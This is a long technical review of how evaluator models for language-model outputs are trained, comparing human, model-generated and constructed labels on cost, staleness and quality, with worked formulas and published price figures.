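# Human and Model-Generated Labels for Training LLM Evaluators: Cost, Staleness and Quality

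## What LLM evaluators are and what they learn from

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to answer written requests. An LLM evaluator is a model that assesses such answers. Developers use evaluators to score new models on benchmarks, to supply the reward when they train a model by trial and error, and to pick the best of several candidate answers before a user sees one. An evaluator usually has to learn to assess answers from examples, each with a verdict, such as which of two answers is better or what score out of 5 an answer deserves. The verdicts can come from people, other models or, for some questions, an automatic check. The choice affects how much the examples cost, how many are wrong and how long they stay useful.

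Before LLMs could evaluate answers, developers relied on experts or automatic metrics, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the drawbacks of both. Experts can judge an answer as a whole and in context, but they are expensive, hard to find in large numbers, and not always consistent. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE cost almost nothing and scale to any volume, but they mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text. This makes them poor at grading stories, since two good stories on the same theme may have few words in common. An LLM can take meaning into account and still grade thousands of answers in an afternoon, though its judgments may not be accurate enough.

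### Judges and reward models

A judge is an evaluator that writes its verdict as text, often after an explanation. Depending on the instructions, it may give a score, answer yes or no, choose between two responses, or select from a longer list. Choosing between two responses is the most common task, according to *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Some judges are general-purpose models with a suitable prompt. Others are trained further on examples of judging, and the source of the labels matters for this second group.

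A reward model outputs a number for each response. Developers typically make one by taking a language model and replacing its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that produces a single score. The score means little except in comparison with the scores of other responses. For example, in *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave one reward model a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the sentence scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, reduced the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66.

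The two forms are becoming less distinct. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *JudgeBench* that developers can use a judge's preferences as the reward in training, which makes the judge a kind of reward model that generates text.

### The parts of a training example

*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an evaluator's input and output. The input consists of the evaluation instructions (the task and the criteria), the original question, and one or more responses. The output is a judgement, sometimes preceded by a written critique. The invented example below shows each part and the people or machines that might have produced it.

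| Part | In this example | Possible authors |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation instructions | "Choose the correct answer. If both are correct, choose the clearer one." | The team that first collected the verdicts, or a later team reusing them |
| Question | "Write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list." | A user, a contractor, an exam setter, a model |
| Response A | `return sorted(nums)[-2]`, with helpful comments | Usually a model |
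| Response B | `return sorted(set(nums))[-2]`, without comments | Usually a model |
| Critique (optional) | "A counts a repeated maximum twice. For [5, 5, 3] it returns 5, and the answer is 3." | Occasionally a person, more often a model |
| Label | B is better | A person, a model or a procedure |

Each part also has its own date, which makes the phrase "human data" ambiguous. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* that datasets with human verdicts usually contain only the verdict, because written critiques are expensive to collect. To train their judge, SFR-Judge, they had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write the critiques. They kept the original instructions to annotators where they could find them and otherwise wrote new ones. So a "human" example in such a collection may consist of two machine-written responses, a person's choice between them, criteria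 that a researcher wrote later, and an explanation by a model that did not make the choice.

Some human-labeled datasets also include explanations. HelpSteer3, one of the datasets in the training pool of *RightDiff* (2026), has explanations by the professional annotators who made the choices. But an experiment that replaces "human data" with "synthetic data" often changes the responses and critiques as well as the verdicts, so the result could be due to any of these changes.

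### Three sources of labels

A human label is one where a person made the final decision, even if they ran the code or asked a chatbot for help. The coding question above might be labeled much as in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), which recruited 73 annotators through the online platform Prolific. They saw a Python problem with two solutions and marked their preference on a six-point scale, from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B). An engineer who thinks of repeated values will mark 5, but one in a hurry may see two one-line functions that appear to do the same thing and choose A for its comments.

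A model label comes from an LLM that receives the instructions, the question and both responses, and returns a verdict. If the model identifies what `set` is for, it answers B. There is reason to expect it to do so on questions like this one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort combining human and machine labelling, rates LLMs as more efficient and more reliable than human annotators on maths and coding, since the annotators may not be experts in every kind of problem. Models also have weaknesses, including a tendency to favour whichever response comes first or second. A common precaution is to run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time.

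A label by construction follows from how the example was made. One method is to check each response against a known answer. On the input [5, 5, 3], function A returns 5 and function B returns 3. The correct answer is 3, so B is labeled the better function. Another method is to start from the correct program, B, and break it by deleting the call to `set`, so the label is known before anyone reads the code. The Code-Preference-Pairs dataset, which *RightDiff* also uses, takes this second approach. Giveaways such as comments mentioning the error were removed so that an evaluator could not learn to spot the comment instead of the bug. Xu and colleagues use both methods. They insert errors into correct software calls, and they sample up to 20 responses to a question with a known answer and sort them into right and wrong.

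Labels by construction are not always as reliable as they sound. *ACECODER* (2025) based its coding data on test cases written by an LLM, and many of those tests were wrong. It had a stronger model solve each problem and dropped every test that the model's solution failed, so labels that look purely mechanical still depend partly on a model's judgement. Correct tests can also be incomplete. If no test contains a repeated maximum, A and B both pass and the example yields no label. Tests also can't measure whether A is easier to read. Matters of taste usually have no procedure to run, so a person or a model has to choose the better response.

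### How labels enter training

Reward models learn from pairs by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into the probability of winning a comparison. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, state it for language models. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

Training adjusts the model to make the labelled choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

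loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The correct Schrödinger sentence scores 0.01 higher than the short false one, so the formula gives it a 50.2% chance of winning, and the loss is about 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. Against the long false sentence, its chance is 45.5% and the loss is 0.79. A training step on either pair would raise the correct sentence's score and lower the false one's. The direction depends only on the labels, so swapping "chosen" and "rejected" would reverse it.

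A judge has to produce text, so it also needs text to imitate, which the dataset rarely contains. The simplest solution is rejection sampling. For their FARE evaluators, Xu and colleagues have the model being trained write four critiques for each example, each ending in a verdict. They keep one critique at random from those whose verdict matches the label, and discard the example if none does. They then train the model to reproduce the critiques they kept and move on to the next batch. Other developers sample the critiques from a separate teacher model.

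Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also trains on the critiques that rejection sampling discards. It raises the probability of critiques whose verdict matched the label and lowers the probability of those whose verdict did not. The loss again has the Bradley-Terry form, but the score of a critique is now a constant times the logarithm of the probability that the model being trained gives the text divided by the probability that a frozen reference model gives it. For SFR-Judge, the researchers sampled 20 outputs per example and sorted them by whether the verdict matched the label. They also made pairs that contained only the verdicts, because only a few words in a long critique express the decision and the other words can weaken their effect on training.

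Finally, in reinforcement learning, the judge writes several critiques of the same example, and each critique earns a reward of 1 if its verdict agrees with the label and 0 if not. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common variant, in which the algorithm compares each reward with the group average. If six of eight critiques agree with the label, the average is 0.75. Training then makes each of the six slightly more likely and each of the other two less likely, with an adjustment three times as large for the two. The adjustment applies to every word in a critique.

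In all four methods, "correct" means "agrees with the label". Suppose the training set includes the hurried engineer's verdict that A is the better answer to the coding question. The reward model learns to score A above B. Rejection sampling keeps the critiques that praise A's comments and drops the one that mentions [5, 5, 3]. DPO trains the judge away from that critique, and reinforcement learning gives it no reward. One wrong label among many thousands may do little harm, but if the labellers keep making the same mistake, the evaluator will learn to make it too.

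A correct label does not guarantee a sound critique, because a judge choosing between two verdicts can be right by chance. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared judges' critiques with the human-written ones in HelpSteer3 and found that 20–30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, rising to 44% for one judge with 7 billion parameters. Their measure counts a critique as flawed when it misses the points the annotators made, even if it instead identifies a real fault they overlooked. When the researchers rewarded overlap with the human critiques as well as correct verdicts, accuracy rose. A critique that ended in the wrong verdict still received no reward, whatever else it contained.

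### Three kinds of staleness

People who call labelled data "stale" may mean that its responses are no longer typical. This response shift happens because models improve, so an evaluator no longer meets the mistakes found in old examples. *Llama 2* (2023) describes it happening within a single project. The team collected human preferences in weekly batches and used them to improve their chat model, whose outputs then drifted away from those in the earlier batches. In the coding example, the label "B" stays correct, but if current models no longer forget about repeated values, an evaluator can learn little from the pair. Correcting for response shift requires new responses, and who labels them is a separate decision.

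The standards for judging a response can also change, most clearly in safety. Drawing on experience at OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) write in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that human safety labels go out of date as guidelines evolve, and that relabelling is slow and expensive. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) described one such change. Earlier training had favoured flatly refusing risky requests, but the new aim was to help as far as safety allowed. An old label that prefers a flat refusal to a careful partial answer may now be wrong.

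Raters' standards also drift without notice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They looked only at pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For those pairs, the share of votes saying that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Votes from the same network address also showed the rise over time, so changes in who was voting don't fully explain it. The voting log contains no prompt text, so the researchers had to control for harder questions through tags and other recorded features, which is a weaker test than reading the prompts. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner was flat in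 2024. It seems that scores and pass marks from 2023 may need adjusting, while judgments that one answer is better than another held up over the period the data cover.

The third complaint concerns labels that were wrong from the start because the labeller could not check the response. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) shows how this happens. Experienced contractors reviewed code containing deliberately inserted bugs and found far fewer of them than the models did, although the median task took them 50 minutes. Some lacked the specialist knowledge that the code required. Such errors are easy to confuse with ageing because they should become more common as answers get harder to check, even if the labellers work exactly as before. Fresh responses would not help, and might make things worse. The labeller needs more expertise, better tools or a known answer to check against.

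### Four benchmarks

Four tests come up repeatedly in research on evaluators:

- **RewardBench**, by Lambert and colleagues, tests whether an evaluator prefers the better of two responses in ordinary chat, trickier chat, safety and reasoning, including correct code against buggy code.
- **JudgeBench**, by Tan and colleagues, tests whether it can tell a correct answer from a subtly wrong one in 350 pairs on difficult knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding questions.
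- **RM-Bench**, by Liu and colleagues, tests whether it notices small errors of substance and ignores length and formatting.
- **PPE** (Preference Proxy Evaluations), which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced, tests agreement with 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena and with verifiably correct answers, as a forecast of how good a model the evaluator would help to train.

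Researchers often report JudgeBench results as consistent accuracy, the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders of presentation. Random guessing scores 25% on this measure, so a score of 45% may look poor but is 20 points above chance.

Benchmarks also consist of labelled examples, and they go stale in the same ways. Frick and colleagues found that among the top reward models of 2024, a higher RewardBench score was associated with slightly worse results in actual training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the benchmark with one built from new human-written prompts, on which models scored about 20 points lower on average.

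## What published training sets contain and why they mix sources

The first trained judges learned mostly from other models. PandaLM (2023) was trained to imitate verdicts by GPT-3.5, and JudgeLM, later that year, to imitate verdicts by GPT-4. For Prometheus, GPT-4 wrote both the feedback and the responses it assessed. Auto-J, also from 2023, was already a hybrid. Its developers had GPT-4 produce critiques with verdicts and kept the ones that matched an existing label, according to Wang and colleagues' paper on SFR-Judge. Judges trained on people's choices were still small experiments. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), which lists the recipes of open judges, reports that one of them, built on the chat model Vicuna-13B, was trained on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena.

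A judge trained on GPT-4's text can look thorough when GPT-4 also decides what a thorough critique contains. Wang and colleagues graded critiques with MetaCritique, a method in which GPT-4 writes a reference critique, splits the critique being graded into single statements, and checks how many are true and how much of the reference they cover. Auto-J's critiques covered 70.7% of the reference, about the same as those of the much larger SFR-Judge-70B (70.5%) and well above those written by people (60.7%). But Auto-J scored only 76.4% for factual accuracy, against 83.2% for people and 93.1% for SFR-Judge-70B. Wang and colleagues attribute Auto-J's coverage to its training on GPT-4's text.

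### FLAMe and the case for human labels only

Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) rejected model labels altogether in *Foundational Autoraters*. They trained an evaluator called FLAMe to reproduce 5.3 million human judgements, which they gathered from earlier research and sorted into 102 tasks. They objected to model labels partly because GPT-4 can be wrong, and a judge that learns from it may pick up its biases and hallucinations. They also warned that training on model outputs may violate the terms of use of commercial services (they cite OpenAI's and Google's), which forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models.

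They also accepted only datasets with permissive licences. A dataset's licence governs who may reuse the collection, but a model provider's terms separately govern what customers may do with the model's text. A collection of GPT-4 verdicts could therefore be freely licensed and still breach the provider's terms.

Reusing old judgements took little labour. Each dataset on FLAMe's list typically took three to four hours to prepare, including time spent asking the original researchers about unclear documentation. That comes to roughly 200 hours for all 55 datasets.

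The 5.3 million examples include many labels that have nothing to do with chatbots. MNLI, from 2018, records whether one sentence follows from another, CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical, and QQP whether two questions mean the same. Vu and colleagues recast MNLI as evaluation because checking a claim against a source is much the same task. These labels have no obvious reason to go out of date, but they presumably teach a judge little about choosing between two long answers. The collection also includes some human-written answers to instructions, which contain no verdict and are there to keep FLAMe able to follow instructions. FLAMe trained for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, so it saw at most 960,000 examples from the collection.

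### SFR-Judge's two lists

For SFR-Judge, Wang and colleagues drew on FLAMe's list for their human data but dropped the ban on model labels. They list 17 sources as human and five as synthetic. Grouped by subject, the sources are:

| Subject | Listed as human | Listed as synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF Helpfulness, BeaverTails Helpfulness, HelpSteer, HelpSteer2, Fine-grained RLHF | UltraFeedback, OffsetBias |
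| Safety | HH-RLHF Harmlessness, HH-RLHF Red Teaming, BeaverTails Harmlessness, BeaverTails QA-Classification | None |
| Factual support and summaries | RAGTruth, HaluEval, SEAHORSE, WikiBio Hallucination | None |
| Maths | PRM800K, CHAMP | None |
| Code | CommitPack | CodeUltraFeedback, COFFEE |
| Scoring against a custom rubric | None | Prometheus |

The training sets include synthetic sources to teach particular skills. Wang and colleagues give the example of fine-grained evaluation. The Prometheus data suits this skill because each response comes with its own scoring rubric, which a vote between two chatbots lacks.

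Because the list gives no sizes, readers cannot tell from the count of 17 to five how much of the training was human. One person's choice can also appear in several of the 680,000 training pairs, so that figure is not the number of labelled examples. Pairs of right and wrong critiques make up 70% of the total, and verdict-only pairs another 15%. In the remaining 15%, the judge reads an evaluation and reconstructs the response it was about, with the original response as the right answer and an attempt by Llama-3.1-8B as the wrong one.

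Wang and colleagues did not check that the reasoning in Llama-3.1-70B's critiques supported its verdicts. The largest SFR-Judge started from the same Llama model, so it was in effect trained on its own best outputs. It improved less over its starting model than the smaller judges did over theirs, which the researchers attribute to this overlap.

### "Human" labels that no annotator gave

Some entries in the human column are doubtful. Vu and colleagues turned CommitPack, a collection of code changes from GitHub, into pairs of correct and buggy programs and trained FLAMe to pick the correct one. A programmer who commits a fix has in a sense judged the old version to be worse, but the label comes from how the pairs were constructed, not from someone comparing two answers and recording a preference.

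HaluEval, a dataset about invented facts, has both human and synthetic labels. People marked the inventions in one set of ChatGPT responses. For the rest, ChatGPT was asked to write false answers, so the label follows from the request. The training data lists for FLAMe and SFR-Judge both include HaluEval but don't show which part was used. COFFEE, a set of buggy programs and corrections, is in FLAMe's all-human collection, but Wang and colleagues list it as synthetic in SFR-Judge's training data.

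This matters most for code. All four of FLAMe's coding sources consist of correct and buggy programs, so its results on code are not evidence about human judgement. The same is true of FLAMe-RM, a version with some extra training for reward-model benchmarks. Vu and colleagues describe the four datasets used for that training as human preference judgements, but one of them, CommitPack, consists of correct and buggy programs.

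### FARE and the date cutoffs

Wang and colleagues focused their human data on responses from 2023 onward, though three of their 17 human entries come from HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published in 2022. For FARE, Xu and colleagues preferred data from 2024 onward, arguing that newer datasets have the most up-to-date responses and fresh annotations. They still included HH-RLHF and two datasets from 2023, BeaverTails and the first HelpSteer.

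The exceptions, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, are the only sources that FARE lists under safety, so all of its safety labels come from datasets older than its own cutoff. This is awkward because safety is the area where developers' standards have most clearly changed.

This older and newer public data totaled 1.4 million examples, with annotations by people and leading models. Xu and colleagues divide their sources into "existing" and "synthetic", but they draw the line differently from SFR-Judge. They list OffsetBias as existing, although it is classed as synthetic for SFR-Judge. They also list Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains inserted bugs, as existing. Readers can't work out from the list what share of FARE's labels came from people.

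Xu and colleagues found three gaps in the 1.4 million examples. The data had too little verification, where the judge decides whether a single answer is correct. Its comparisons were mostly about chat, and it lacked the harder question sets that developers had recently made for training reasoning models. The team filled these gaps with about 1.1 million synthetic examples, bringing the total to 2.5 million. They inserted errors into software calls, including arguments of the wrong type, missing arguments and malformed JSON. The reasoning responses, whose answers were checked, came from 12 models ranging from Ministral-8B to GPT-4.1.

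These responses are new, but several of the question sets behind them are old. ReClor dates from 2020, and MATH and StrategyQA from 2021. When the right answer to a question is known, a developer can replace stale responses without writing new questions or hiring annotators. This doesn't help with safety or taste, because those questions have no answer key.

### Training sets of 2026

The 2026 judges with documented training data use smaller sets and draw largely on the same public collections. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 60,000 pairs for *EnGRICH*. Of these, 12,000 come from HelpSteer3 and include human-written critiques. The other 48,000 have only verdicts and come from six sources, including Code-Preference-Pairs, a set of maths solutions and HH-RLHF, which was released four years earlier. *AdaJudge* (2026) did not mix sources. It used only HelpSteer3, about 40,500 human-labelled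 pairs, to train reward models of different designs on the same data.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a pool of about 109,000 pairs from four public sources, apparently the same pool that *RightDiff* used. A large open model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote an evaluation of each pair, with criteria, a verdict on each criterion and a final preference. The researchers discarded every pair where Qwen's preference contradicted the dataset's label. This filter should remove many mistakes by annotators, but it will also remove pairs where the annotator was right and Qwen was wrong, which is where human labels add the most.

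*Rewarding Creativity* (2026), on a judge of short stories, did nearly the opposite. A teacher model wrote reasoning for human-labelled pairs of stories. When its predictions were inconsistent or depended on the order of the stories, the researchers saved the pair for reinforcement learning, where the human label decides the reward. They enlarged this set with clearer cases, on which several leading models agreed. Keeping the difficult pairs seems the better policy for stories, where disagreement is more likely to mean a close call than a wrong label.

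### Which reasons the builders tested

The builders give five main reasons for choosing or combining sources. To test a reason properly, they would have to run an ablation, which means training the same judge with and without the source.

| Reason | Where it appears | Ablation by the builders |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Wang and colleagues: fine-grained rating. Xu and colleagues: reasoning, tool use, verification | None comparing label sources |
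| Critiques | Wang and colleagues: Llama critiques. Li and colleagues: a small human-written set | Li and colleagues varied the number of human critiques |
| Recency | Wang and colleagues: 2023 onward. Xu and colleagues: 2024 onward | None for either cutoff |
| Licences | Vu and colleagues: no outputs of proprietary models | None, as this is a legal constraint |
| Price | Vu, Wang and Li, each with colleagues | None |

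Vu and colleagues came closest to testing which sources a judge needs. They took a half-trained FLAMe, trained it briefly on one task at a time, and noted whether each category of RewardBench improved. They then gave the helpful tasks more weight in a new mixture. The resulting judge scored 87.0% on RewardBench, against 86.0% for FLAMe, with about one twenty-fifth of the training examples. But it did worse on several other tests, scoring 48.7% against FLAMe's 69.9% on one that involves picking the continuation of a text that people prefer. The value of a source therefore depended heavily on the test. The experiment could not compare human labels with model labels, because every candidate source came from the supposedly human pool. Vu and colleagues also report that FLAMe beats Prometheus-2, which learned from model outputs, but the two judges differ in their starting model and amount of data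 too.

The ablations for SFR-Judge and FARE mostly concern the form of the training examples. Removing the verdict-only pairs cut the smallest SFR-Judge's average on comparison tasks from 80.9% to 76.3%. For FARE, Xu and colleagues varied the share of verdict-only examples and the order of training. These results do not show whether FARE needed its synthetic data or would have done as well with more data of the existing kind.

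Sometimes no suitable label exists, so coverage hardly needs testing. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* includes a judge of whether a text reads as if an AI wrote it. The researchers had a dataset that records who wrote each text, but this doesn't show how the text reads, because a person can write like a machine. So they labeled the texts by a majority vote of five leading models.

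**Critiques.** EnGRICH has the clearest ablation of human critiques. Li and colleagues used the same 60,000 pairs and verdicts throughout and supplied human critiques for none, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 of the pairs. The judge's accuracy and the quality of its own critiques both rose with the number of human critiques.

The method does not simply train the judge to copy people's critiques. Another model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turns each human critique into a checklist of points that a good critique should make. A helper model learns to write such checklists, including for pairs that have no human critique, and to mark each point in the judge's critique as matched, missing or incorrect. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique scores

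F = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

With three matches, one omission and one mistake, F is 6/9, or 0.67. A judge gets 1 plus a fixed multiple of F for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. This builds on work by Wang, Wang and colleagues, who trained a model to predict a single score for critiques of pairs without a human explanation.

The checklists allow 12,000 human critiques to influence training on the other 48,000 pairs. When Li and colleagues removed this guidance from those pairs, their 12-billion-parameter judge's average over seven benchmarks fell from 70.3% to 67.4%. Training a model to imitate the human critiques was less reliable, and left a 4-billion-parameter model slightly worse than before (61.4% against 62.9%). The experiment shows that human explanations can add something to human verdicts, but not that people have to write them, because Li and colleagues did not run the same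 method with critiques by a strong model.

**Recency.** No ablation supports either cutoff. Xu and colleagues cite the experiments of Singh and colleagues on judges and changing responses, but as support for using many responding models. Testing a cutoff would require comparing judges trained on equal amounts of data from before and after the date, with the same tasks and kinds of annotator. Without these controls, a newer dataset might help because it has better annotators or harder questions.

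Licence rules can push a developer towards either human or model-generated labels. They led Vu and colleagues to use only human labels. *ufakzeka-karar* (2026) describes the opposite outcome for a Turkish model that is similar to an LLM judge and chooses among fixed options. The model's build fails if any training file lacks an approved licence. For tasks such as spotting phishing messages and grading student answers, the project found no licensed Turkish data with human labels. It filled the gap with about 10,000 rows, mostly machine-written, and labelled them with two LLMs that were not used to write them.

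Labels by construction don't entirely remove the problem. Three of the 12 models that wrote responses for FARE are OpenAI's. Checking their answers against a key keeps the models' judgments out of the labels, but the training set still contains their text.

Vu et al. call new human judgements costly and slow to collect, and Wang et al. and Li et al. say the same of human critiques, but none of them reports what a human or model-generated label would have cost. Wang et al. expect that SFR-Judge may need new annotations as language models develop, so the expense can recur. They suggest that the judge could help produce these annotations, which would save labour but risk feeding the judge's own mistakes back into its training data.

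## What labels cost and how many a budget buys

Published prices for a single label range from about $0.0002 to more than $300. A label's value also depends on the kind of mistakes in it, and with some kinds, ten thousand cheap labels are worth less than a hundred good ones.

### Prices and times per label

The most detailed comparison is in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which trained models on AI preferences and on human ones. Its cost estimate is for choosing the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The prompt averaged 830 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written. With one run for each order of the summaries, a label would cost

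2 × (830 × 0.03 + 61 × 0.06) / 1,000 = 0.057 dollars,

or about 6 cents. For the human price, the researchers took the list price of Google Cloud's annotation service, about 11 cents per 50 words. The post and summaries came to 304 words, which makes 67 cents, or eleven times the model's price. This was a catalogue rate for simple classification, and nobody paid it for these labels.

Model prices have since fallen sharply. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) labelled pairs with an open model, Qwen-3-32B, at the hosting company Groq's July 2026 rates: $0.29 per million tokens read and $0.59 per million written. At those rates the Reddit task would cost about 0.05 cents, a hundredth of the GPT-4 price. Their own labels cost more because they asked the model to judge each pair 32 times and took the majority verdict. Almost all the money went on judging. For the chat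 data, labelling cost $1,053, compared with $16 for writing it.

Published prices for human labels show no such fall. Banerjee and colleagues had to rely on a 2022 project that cost at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 examples. Its crowd workers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, which is different work from comparing two finished answers. Banerjee and colleagues settled on $1.30 a label and found that their conclusions held between $1.00 and $1.60. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives a lower price range for its own annotators, who spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on a pair. Fewer than 20 people together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. At that pace, they would have needed most of a year to label the 105,000 chat pairs that Qwen labelled.

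Harder material takes longer to label. The 64 annotators in *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) needed a median of 82 seconds to assess a piece of writing feedback. *MRMR* (2025), a test of searching through expert-level text and images, paid annotators $7 an hour to work on questions in their own academic subject. Each question took them 10 minutes, and a second person took 4 minutes to check it. *JudgmentBench* (2026) asked 51 lawyers to grade legal work and encouraged them to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation. It valued their time at $125 an hour for those recruited through a data company and $1,000 an hour for those from a partner law firm, for a total of $48,500.

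The price of model labels varies nearly as much. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgements. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, compared GPT-4 and Claude Opus with open models whose prompts and settings they had tuned. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded long research reports, and 2,304 evaluations cost $629. The table converts these figures to a price per label.

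| Labeller and task | Cost per label | Date of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker, two short summaries | $0.67 (list price) | 2023 | *RLAIF vs. RLHF* |
| Crowd worker, provoking harmful answers | $1.30–1.55 | 2022 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Trained annotator, two answers | $0.10–0.70 | 2025 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Subject specialist, one question | $1.17, or $1.63 with checking | 2025 | *MRMR* |
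| Lawyer, one evaluation of 20 minutes | $42 or $333 | 2026 | *JudgmentBench* |
| GPT-4, two short summaries | $0.06 | 2023 | *RLAIF vs. RLHF* |
| GPT-4, chat answers | $0.04 | 2023 | *JudgeLM* |
| GPT-4 or Claude Opus, two chat answers | $0.05 or $0.075 | 2024 estimate | Salinas and colleagues |
| Tuned open models, two chat answers | $0.0002–0.0005 | 2025 | Salinas and colleagues |
| Qwen-3-32B, two answers, 32 votes | $0.010–0.019 | July 2026 | Banerjee and colleagues |
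| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one long report | $0.27 | 2026 | *DRBench Pro* |

A model label can therefore cost more than a human one, but only because the tasks differ. A human annotator would charge more than 10 cents to read a long research report.

### What the price per label leaves out

The estimate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* excludes the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the model. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* (2023) shows some of the human work involved. About 200 annotators took a training course that ended in a test on 35 responses, and at least two people then reviewed every annotation.

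In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people rated each response, and two more joined when the three disagreed strongly. Agreement on helpfulness was poor at first, 0.465 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.706 after the team worked through unclear cases with the annotation company, Scale AI, and the company dropped unreliable annotators. The team excluded about half of the annotations. If three ratings remained for each response in the dataset, people must have made about six, so at a dollar per rating, each response kept would cost roughly six dollars, before paying the reviewers.

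Neither this dataset nor its successor has a published price. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five judgements on each pair and required annotators to have relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for code. A typical pair, with the conversation before it, runs to about 1,000 words. At Google's 2023 rate, one judgement would cost about $2.20, and three on each of the 40,476 pairs would cost roughly $270,000. This crude estimate includes no premium for specialists. MultiPref, a smaller dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, also has no published price. It has four judgements on each of its 10,461 pairs, two from crowd workers and two from people with a graduate degree in the subject.

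Model labels also have setup costs. Salinas and colleagues spent about $2,000 searching through 4,480 combinations of model, prompt and settings, enough to buy about four million labels at 48 cents per 1,000. They also needed human votes to tell which combinations were good, and could use existing ones from Chatbot Arena. A developer in a field without such votes would have to pay for some before trusting the cheap judge.

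As the data ages, some of the labeling has to be paid for again. NVIDIA published three HelpSteer datasets between November 2023 and March 2025, and the number of annotators rose from about 200 to about 1,000 to more than 6,400. The HelpSteer2 paper listed the original dataset, then seven months old, among those that needed updating. HelpSteer3 uses responses from models that were popular in August 2024, so the responses were seven months old when it came out.

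Expert panels are especially hard to reassemble. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts judge models' answers to executive decisions, warns that adding newer models becomes steadily less feasible as the organisers lose access to the original experts. New experts would give somewhat different scores, so a fair comparison may require repeating the whole study. A model can judge again for the price of the tokens, if someone still offers it. Groq's price page no longer lists the models and prices that Banerjee and colleagues used, so they had to cite an archived copy.

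### Random mistakes

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias". This means it contains many random mistakes, such as a tired annotator clicking the wrong button, but few that lean in one direction.

Noise is the easier problem, because more labels will fix it. Suppose model A gives the better answer on a share p of questions, and each label has a probability e of being flipped. The labels will then favour A with probability p(1−e) + (1−p)e, which rearranges to

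observed share − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

So A's lead shrinks by a factor of 1−2e. If A wins 60% of the time and a fifth of the labels flip, A appears to win only 56%. The random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so seeing the smaller lead just as clearly takes 1/(1−2e)² times as many:

- With e = 0.2, the factor is 1/0.6², or about 2.8.
- With e = 0.3, it is 1/0.4², or 6.25.

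These multipliers are small next to the differences in price, so if all mistakes were random, there would be hardly any reason to pay for human labels. In 2023, a human label cost eleven times as much as a GPT-4 label, so GPT-4 labels would have been the better buy even if up to 35% of them were randomly flipped and the human labels were perfect. At the prices in Banerjee and colleagues' chat experiment, $1.30 for a human label and about 1 cent for a model label, the limit is 45%, close to the 50% of a coin toss.

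The same arithmetic applies to repeated labels. If three annotators each err independently 20% of the time, their majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. Matching one perfect label takes 1.6 such majorities, or 4.8 individual labels, compared with 2.8 if each annotator labels a different pair. When pairs are cheap to produce, spreading the labels out is more efficient. The HelpSteer2 team had other reasons to repeat labels, since disagreement revealed careless annotators and unclear instructions.

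The formula is only a rough guide for training an evaluator, because it is about estimating a single share, but its main point still applies. As long as flips are equally likely in both directions and happen less than half the time, the better response is still labeled better most of the time. With enough data, an evaluator can learn to rank responses correctly, although its scores will be closer together than they should be.

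### Systematic mistakes

More labels don't remove bias. For an estimate based on n labels,

mean squared error = bias² + variance / n.

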